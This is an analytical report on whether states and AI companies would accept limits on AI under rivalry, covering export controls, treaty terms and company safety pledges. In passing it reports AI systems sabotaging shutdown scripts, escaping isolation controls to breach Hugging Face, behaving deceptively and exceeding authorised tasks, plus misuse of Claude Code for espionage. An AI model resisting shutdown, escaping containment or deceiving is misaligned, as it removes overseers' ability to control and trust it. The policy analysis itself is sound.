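Dodge and Hochberg cited German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet record on arms control and China's conduct under trade agreements as evidence that China would cheat. They also described a 2025 spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code for 80–90% of the work. The group attacked about thirty targets and got into roughly four. The campaign shows that China will use AI against its rivals, but there was no AI agreement for it to break. The broader history does suggest that an agreement without good verification would be worth little.

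They thought such verification was impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. But their policy depends on controlling chips, which inspectors can count. If American officials could track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could probably use some of the same methods to check a limit on large training runs. If smugglers can easily evade the tracking, the chip controls suffer as well.

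Verifying a treaty is more demanding than enforcing an export control, however. An export control is useful even if it only slows a rival down, but a treaty partner needs to be fairly sure that no large violation has gone unnoticed. Dodge and Hochberg gave reasons to doubt that anyone could be sure of this today. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips, and a review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

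Former American officials who support talks have replied that Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and weak points, according to Chow. The United States could learn this even if China never kept a promise. But that prospect also gives China a reason to say little, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified with inspections. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued more modestly in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Such a habit doesn't require trust, so most of the objections to a treaty don't apply to it.

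Dodge and Hochberg also accepted that the technology is dangerous in itself. They described a test in which OpenAI's o3 model was run 100 times and sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of them. When the researchers explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. Keeping chips from China would not make an American model easier to shut down, and developing models as fast as possible leaves less time to fix the problem.

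### Export controls restrain the rival

Rivalry has led governments to impose restraints on AI, though mostly on each other. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had rented such chips abroad because they could not import them. Bessent said the most advanced chip China can buy, with a licence, is still the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia.

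These rules can slow AI development. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips.

Export controls appeal to a government that fears a rival because they limit the rival's models and not its own. Their main drawbacks are lost sales and possible retaliation, so the controls are no evidence that Washington would accept a limit on itself. They may also make a joint limit harder to reach. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

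The United States could equally use the controls to bargain, but perhaps not for long. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, though he thought China was many years behind. Dodge and Hochberg cited estimates that the American advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the United States could probably get better terms from China now than later.

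In October 2026, China proposed its own export limits on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad but not foreigners' use of them over the internet. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. A country that expected only to learn from others would have less reason to restrict its exports this way.

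### When a government holds back its own companies

Fear of an enemy can also lead a government to restrain its own developers. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their research had uncovered.

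On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The acceptance condition assumes that a state without the technology is worse off in a war. But a discovery that others can steal or repeat may help the enemy more than the owner. In that case, a government that fears its enemies has more reason to slow the research. The NSA may have had another motive, though. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might have wanted to use the weaknesses before anyone fixed them.

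The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favoured careful disclosure, but argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. An American pause would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and it could delay repairs that American systems need.

In a similar case in June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Dodge and Hochberg wrote that the department was supposedly responding to research showing that users could get around the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic then withdrew the Mythos and Fable models from public release. The restriction did not last, and Anthropic has since released a newer Fable model to the public.

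### The Paris Call, the Manchester Compact and the UN

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a broad statement of principles, but the United States and Britain did not.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies did, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

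Rivalry with China cannot fully explain who signed the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google and Meta did not, although all five compete with Chinese developers. The call would have required little of the United States or China, which had already agreed to set up an incident channel with each other. They may have stayed out because they objected to outside testers or preferred to deal with each other directly. The signatures are also weak evidence of how willing France or Canada would be to accept a binding limit.

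Two broader proposals followed within weeks. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China has favoured a central role for the UN and the United States has opposed one, but neither appears to have committed to this proposal. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to see it through.

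A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

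No government seems to have publicly committed to the compact by 5 December, but it was only five days old. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India and works by consensus, so Britain may have to soften its text, as the negotiators on autonomous weapons did.

Britain is also reluctant to move first. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

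### Has concern about AI grown enough to offset rivalry?

American policy has changed since February 2025, when Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. By November 2026 the same administration was planning to compare safety tests with China. Bessent still wanted American companies to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So the two governments were concerned enough about AI to start talking while they continued to compete.

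It is much harder to tell whether governments would be concerned enough to accept a real limit. A dialogue or an incident channel puts a state at almost no disadvantage in a war, so even slight concern about the technology is enough to justify one. The agreements so far therefore cannot show how strong that concern has become.

These agreements may also result more from warmer relations than from fear of AI. The same summits dealt with tariffs and farm exports, and officials first discussed AI alongside trade. Gray would have expected rivals to reach easy agreements when relations improved. Evidence against his view would be the incident channel continuing to work through a crisis over Taiwan or a new round of chip controls.

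The clearest sign that concern had overtaken rivalry would be a government delaying its own leading developer's model because the model was hard to control, while a rival's companies continued developing theirs. The NSA's request and the Commerce Department's letter are not examples of this, because fear of what an enemy or criminal might do with the technology could explain both. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is not an example either, since no government ordered it.

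A smaller but useful sign would be a government using the new channel to report a failure in one of its country's models before the other side found out. Washington could also offer to relax some chip controls in exchange for safety tests it could verify, giving up part of its advantage to reduce a shared danger. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could start by defining their minimum guardrails.

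## Do AI companies under competitive pressure behave in the same way, and what would let them hold back?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed frontier models over safety concerns, although no government had ordered them to and their competitors were only months behind. The best-known model of an AI race predicts that close rivals will cut back on safety instead.

### Why close rivals might cut safety

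*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

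How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing to a rival, which Armstrong and colleagues called enmity (e). A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the follower has no reason to cut its safety.

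If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win, so the leader would lose the race by being this careful. The table gives the chance of disaster for other values.

| Leader's lead | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
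| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A team is less careful when a rival is close to it in capability, much as Gray expected of threatened states. But halving e improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Adding teams increases the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If e is 1 and capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

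Real companies differ from the teams in the model, which compete for one prize and suffer no harm from unsafe work until the disaster. A real company can sell the second-best AI system, release another a few months later, and lose customers when a system misbehaves.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also argued that AI developers may be stuck in a race that harms them all, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Jervis described. Dasdan checked the proofs by computer, but they show only what follows if developers face those payoffs. The paper, revised on 26 November 2026, states that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize", but OpenAI had already paused some training that summer, and Anthropic announced a delay four days after the revision. So developers don't always face those payoffs, at least for short delays.

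### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competitors into their safety policies, in nearly opposite ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

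In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

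In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that it had rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time. The rating was for hacking.

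Under earlier versions of its policy, including the two issued in 2025, Anthropic would stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns about slowing down alone.

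Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promised to stay in line with them when it is "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

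OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if a rival is careless, while Anthropic must tighten its own if rivals are careful. The difference matters most when neither company knows what its rivals are doing, because OpenAI would then keep to its stricter standard and Anthropic to its looser one.

Anthropic's own plans can fall well short of its recommendations. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers be able to stop even a leading state's spies from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all critical development work. Anthropic also noted that developers under a credible shared regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Applying the restraint to rivals too would therefore make it less burdensome as well as fairer.

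Anthropic's reason for the change resembles the argument threatened states make. If it paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The essay reported that many observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

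### Delays that companies chose

OpenAI's first delays followed an accident. During internal hacking tests in the summer of 2026, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

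By 18 August OpenAI had put its largest training run on hold and paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Constantin reported that OpenAI also began to require constant monitoring while it trains its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing power they need. OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

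In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a month or two longer for a new version.

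Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. By the company's own account, the delay did not follow an accident. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

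The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated how much these steps would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Waiting periods would do more if companies kept to them for every new model while AI was taking over AI research:

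| Wait before a new model may help build its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians, and the project's forecasts vary widely around them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days was hopelessly inadequate. He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

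Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He and Lifland could both be right. Anthropic may lose customers if a competitor releases a better model during those six weeks, but the six weeks may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

### Were these companies ahead?

In the race model, a team with a long lead can be careful and still stay ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are both among the leaders, but as Amodei describes it, neither is far ahead of the other. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. A comfortable lead therefore doesn't explain the delay well, unless Anthropic expected its rivals to slow down too. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by a similar amount of time that autumn.

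Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the company gave up little by delaying. Outsiders cannot easily check this, though an evaluator with access to the company's training plans could.

Both companies also had ordinary business reasons to wait. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had no concern for wider safety. Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks before its announcement, and calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that expects regulation may want to show lawmakers which rules it can accept.

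Employees also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing of AI development possible. The statement describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A company that ignores such concerns may lose researchers to a competitor.

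Rivalry can be a reason to delay. If a company trains a powerful model before it can protect the weights, the model may be stolen. Anthropic delayed partly to prevent this, so the delay is not clear evidence that it feared the technology more than it feared its competitors.

### How a company differs from a threatened state

The acceptance condition can be adapted to companies by setting t to 1, since a company is always competing. The condition then becomes qd + h > c + s, where c is the business a company loses by holding back and d is what it gains when its rivals hold back too. The benefits h include fewer accidents and lawsuits and easier hiring, while s is what the company loses by letting inspectors in. For a short delay, c is small, so h may be enough even if no rival joins. This would explain why companies delay alone for weeks but want their rivals to join them in longer delays.

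A company that falls behind does not face conquest, and its next model may win back the customers it lost. For most restraints, c should therefore be smaller for a company than for a state giving up a weapon it needs. An exception would be a race in which the first company to automate AI research gained a permanent lead. Coming second might then look like defeat, and e in the race model would be close to 1.

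Governments can also bind all their domestic companies at once, which nobody can do for states. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow frontier development with almost no further preparation. Such a law would bring q close to 1 for domestic competitors. Governments can also discourage restraint, as the Pentagon did when it penalised Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use.

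Companies have less reason than governments to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the victims would be outside the company. A developer bears some of the harm itself, as OpenAI did when its escaped models broke into parts of its research systems, but it will probably give its own losses more weight than everyone else's. Even a well-run company may therefore hold back less than the public would want.

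Company leaders also cite rivalry between states as a reason to keep developing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American law could remove a company's fear of losing to OpenAI or Google, but not the fear of losing to a rival state.

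### Would conditional pledges hold?

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has some support in game theory. Dasdan reviewed results showing that players who meet repeatedly can keep cooperating if they care enough about the future and can detect and punish anyone who cheats. AI companies meet repeatedly, since each releases several models a year.

Detection is harder because a company cannot inspect a rival's unreleased models. Cooperation may also break down near the end of the race, because a company that believes it is months from a decisive lead has little reason to worry about how others will treat it afterwards.

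Another weakness of OpenAI's kind of clause is that a single reckless developer can lower the standard for every company if each promises only to be safer than the most careless one. The requirement not to increase overall risk is meant to limit this, but OpenAI judges its own compliance.

Amodei hopes that companies will copy good practices without any pledge, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. The spread of embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, fits his account. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups. But the White House had recommended similar steps,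 so OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race. Amodei acknowledged the tension. Being ahead makes Anthropic's example more influential, but it also speeds up the field.

### Legal minimum standards

Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts:

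- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help improve its successors;
- measures to pace frontier development more generally.

The government could block a company from releasing a model, or from training and using it internally, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wanted states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed on both points.

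OpenAI has asked for some of the same things. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it supported government testing before release and pacing development through both joint action by companies and government measures. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Rules limited to frontier models would fall mostly on the companies asking for them, though companies that support such rules may hope to burden smaller competitors.

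A legal minimum solves the main problem with acting alone, because a careful company no longer loses customers to careless domestic competitors. It is less effective against foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. If American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei thinks, that delay would usually use up at least a sixth of their lead. The United States might be able to accept this, but not the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small. Lifland concluded that a slowdown of that length would probably need an agreement with China.

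### Shared testing

Pledges and laws both depend on someone being able to check what companies do. Amodei described embedding evaluators in companies as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator working inside several companies could tell each of them that the others were keeping their promises.

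The evaluator would also learn secrets that a competitor could use. Coe and Vaynman's inspection problem applies here too, but the danger is lost business rather than an air strike. OpenAI's pilot has rules for a secure site, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A government can also punish an evaluator who leaks secrets, which is harder when the inspector works for a foreign state.

In the race model, sharing information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and capabilities again range from 0 to 1. The chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and averages 67% when both teams know each other's capabilities and their own. When the teams learn that they are close, both have more reason to take risks. Evaluators might therefore do more good by reporting whether each company's safeguards work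 than by publishing exactly how capable its unreleased models are. However, capabilities cannot stay entirely secret, because the safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do.

### Antitrust law and the subscribers' lawsuit

Unlike states, which may lawfully agree to limit their weapons, companies that agree to slow their products may break the law. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, but it generally leaves a company free to delay its own product. The delays by OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore much safer legally than a joint pause would be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recognised that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

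On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public support for the same policy is weak evidence of a secret agreement. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and it may make company lawyers wary of any conversation about the pace of AI development.

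The lawsuit is a particular problem for conditional pledges, which fit the theory of cooperation best but also carry the most legal risk. A company that announces it will slow down if its rivals do has made something close to an offer, and a plaintiff could argue that a rival accepted it by slowing down.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In such guidance, regulators could assure companies that they may share test methods and incident reports, and warn them not to discuss prices or release dates.

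However, guidance from regulators does not stop private customers from suing, although a court may take it into account. A waiver passed by Congress could block such lawsuits, but companies might use the protected talks to keep prices high or newcomers out. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the waiver to named safety topics and requiring a government official to attend. A legal minimum standard mostly avoids the problem, because companies can obey the same law without making agreements with each other.

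## What terms would let a threatened state join an AI agreement?

No national law can bind a rival state, so a threatened state must look for protection in the terms of an agreement. In the acceptance condition, t(qd − c) + h − s > 0, the terms can raise rival coverage (q), reduce what the state gives up (c), add peacetime benefits (h) or reduce the harm from inspection (s). Most of these terms also have a drawback, often because the rival gets them too.

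### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which shows how much a strict agreement might require of states. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) could lead to human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

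The draft by Scher and colleagues measures training by the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
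| Training a model with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping AI chips together with more power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared sites open to inspection |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group that stayed under the chip limit could not easily train a banned model in secret. The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025 and took about three times the permitted amount of computation to train.

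A cap on computing power would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations in a little over four years would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, adds that some research, such as work on methods for training one model across many separate sites, could defeat the checks.

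The draft also assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research on their own. Developers now use their models in that research, so a cap on new training would leave more of the danger in place than it would have in 2025.

### Obligations that wait for a rival

A threatened state could sign an agreement whose duties begin only when named rivals have joined. This protects it from the worst case, in which it holds back while a rival remains legally free to continue. When the duties start, the rivals are also more likely to hold back, although they may still cheat. The drawback is that the duties may never start.

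The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is a warning against letting single states block an agreement. It opened for signature in 1996 but can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. This rule was meant to guarantee wide coverage, but it gave each of the 44 a veto, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. Of the 44, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States signed, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

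A shorter list would reduce this problem. A small state usually fears one or two neighbours, so it could make its own duties depend on whether they join and let the treaty take effect for everyone else. Two rivals could still wait for each other. A common starting date would prevent that, but announcing it in advance would give developers a reason to finish their largest training runs before then.

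Votes and ratifications rarely show whether a state objects to a limit or fears being the only one bound by it. Conditional signatures would also help distinguish the two, because a state that refuses to sign even on the condition that its rival joins probably objects to the limit itself.

### The right to match a rival

Another way to protect a state is to let it exceed the limit if a rival does. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Under the treaty's "escalator" clause, if an outside power's shipbuilding harmed a member's security, that member could tell the others how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and then build it. The other members could increase their own fleets in proportion.

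The clause covered building by outsiders, but an AI agreement could give members the same right if another member broke the rules. That right would lower c, because the state would be at a disadvantage only until it caught up, but it would also make the agreement less stable. Under the 1930 rule, one outsider's shipbuilding could raise the ceiling for every member, including members that had nothing to fear from that outsider.

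The next naval treaty, signed in 1936, showed that a right to match can come too late. It limited battleships to 14-inch guns, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five powers that had signed the 1922 treaty failed to ratify the new one by 1 April 1937. As expected, Japan refused. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936, so it was left with 14-inch guns. The United States was on a different schedule and could still fit the larger ones.

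Increasing the limit on the ships' weight took longer because the members had to agree on a new figure. In 1938 they raised it from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. British and American officials believed Japan's new battleships would weigh at least 43,000 tons, but the ships weighed well over 60,000.

The naval treaties also required members to declare what they were building. Governments hesitated to accuse one another of false declarations because they lacked solid evidence and would be alleging a breach of international law. A clause that depends on a simple fact, such as whether a state has ratified by a set date, is easier to use than one that depends on proving a violation.

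In an AI agreement, the right to match would most help countries with spare chips, electricity and engineers. A small state could not build as many data centres as a major power even if allowed to. It might gain more from a promise that allies would lend it computing power, or share their best defensive systems, if the rival broke the limit.

### How long the limit lasts and how a state can leave

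Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the terms for ending eight earlier agreements, including the 1922 naval treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None defined a goal that, once achieved, would allow the limits to end. The terms mainly covered states that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommended a fixed five-year cap on training compute. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could safely use more computing power. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

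A fixed period lowers c because the state gives up less if it later regrets joining. The plan follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to study the problem and settled the binding measures later. Finke reversed part of that order by starting the limits at once and leaving only the conditions for lifting them until later. The weakness is that developers who expect the cap to end can spend the five years preparing to race. Some of the possible conditions could also be manipulated. For example, if the cap ended after a long enough period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident.

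Finke would also let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre for them, a member with a longer notice period might still be bound when the outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short; about 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. If no outsider were capable of building frontier AI, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

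That reasoning assumes the danger comes from outside the agreement. A threatened state may be more afraid of a neighbour that has joined and could leave. It would want a short notice period for itself and a long one for the neighbour, but the same clause normally applies to both. An easy exit lowers q as well as the state's own c. If a major power gave notice and began training four months later, a small state could do little in that time except look for help.

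Scher and colleagues' proposal would make leaving much harder. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This keeps q high, since a rival gains little by joining and then leaving. But a state that joined and then left could end up weaker than if it had never signed, which raises c. A government that doubts its neighbour's intentions would find that risk hard to accept.

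The landmine ban's Article 20 blocks withdrawal during a war, which gives governments that fear a war a reason to leave while they are still at peace. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting a state that is attacked suspend particular limits until the fighting ends. The drawback is that the agreement would protect people least during a war.

### Exemptions for defence

Negotiators can also lower c by letting a state keep the systems it needs to defend itself. The ban on lasers that blind permanently has held partly for this reason. CNAS noted that armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind soldiers only temporarily but have much the same effect in battle.

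An AI agreement might exempt software that detects missiles, directs air defences or repairs flaws in a country's own computer networks. But the same abilities can serve an attack. A model that finds flaws in its owner's networks can also find them in an enemy's power grid. The rival would have the exemption too, so d falls along with c. If the exemption is wide enough to let a major power train almost anything, the small state gets little from the agreement.

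The safest exemptions are probably narrow ones that name a task and limit how general the model may be. A model that only tracks aircraft on radar is less worrying than a general model that its owner describes as defensive. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar provision for civilian uses. Its technical body could approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, but the United States and China could each veto the decision. Under the same rule, either country could block an air defence exemption for a small state that feared it.

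### Access to AI as a reward for joining

Some proposals are meant to raise h by giving members things outsiders cannot have. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed export controls to keep high-end hardware from countries outside an agreement, along with technical help for countries inside it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could normally buy AI chips from one another and keep running existing models, while outsiders would normally be refused.

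These benefits could be large for a country that makes no chips. They would also leave it dependent on its suppliers, who could threaten to cut it off to demand other concessions. The suppliers also take a risk, because a state might join, collect the hardware and leave. Scher and colleagues therefore put tighter controls on the machines that make chips than on the chips themselves. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a state with its own factory could keep making them long after it left.

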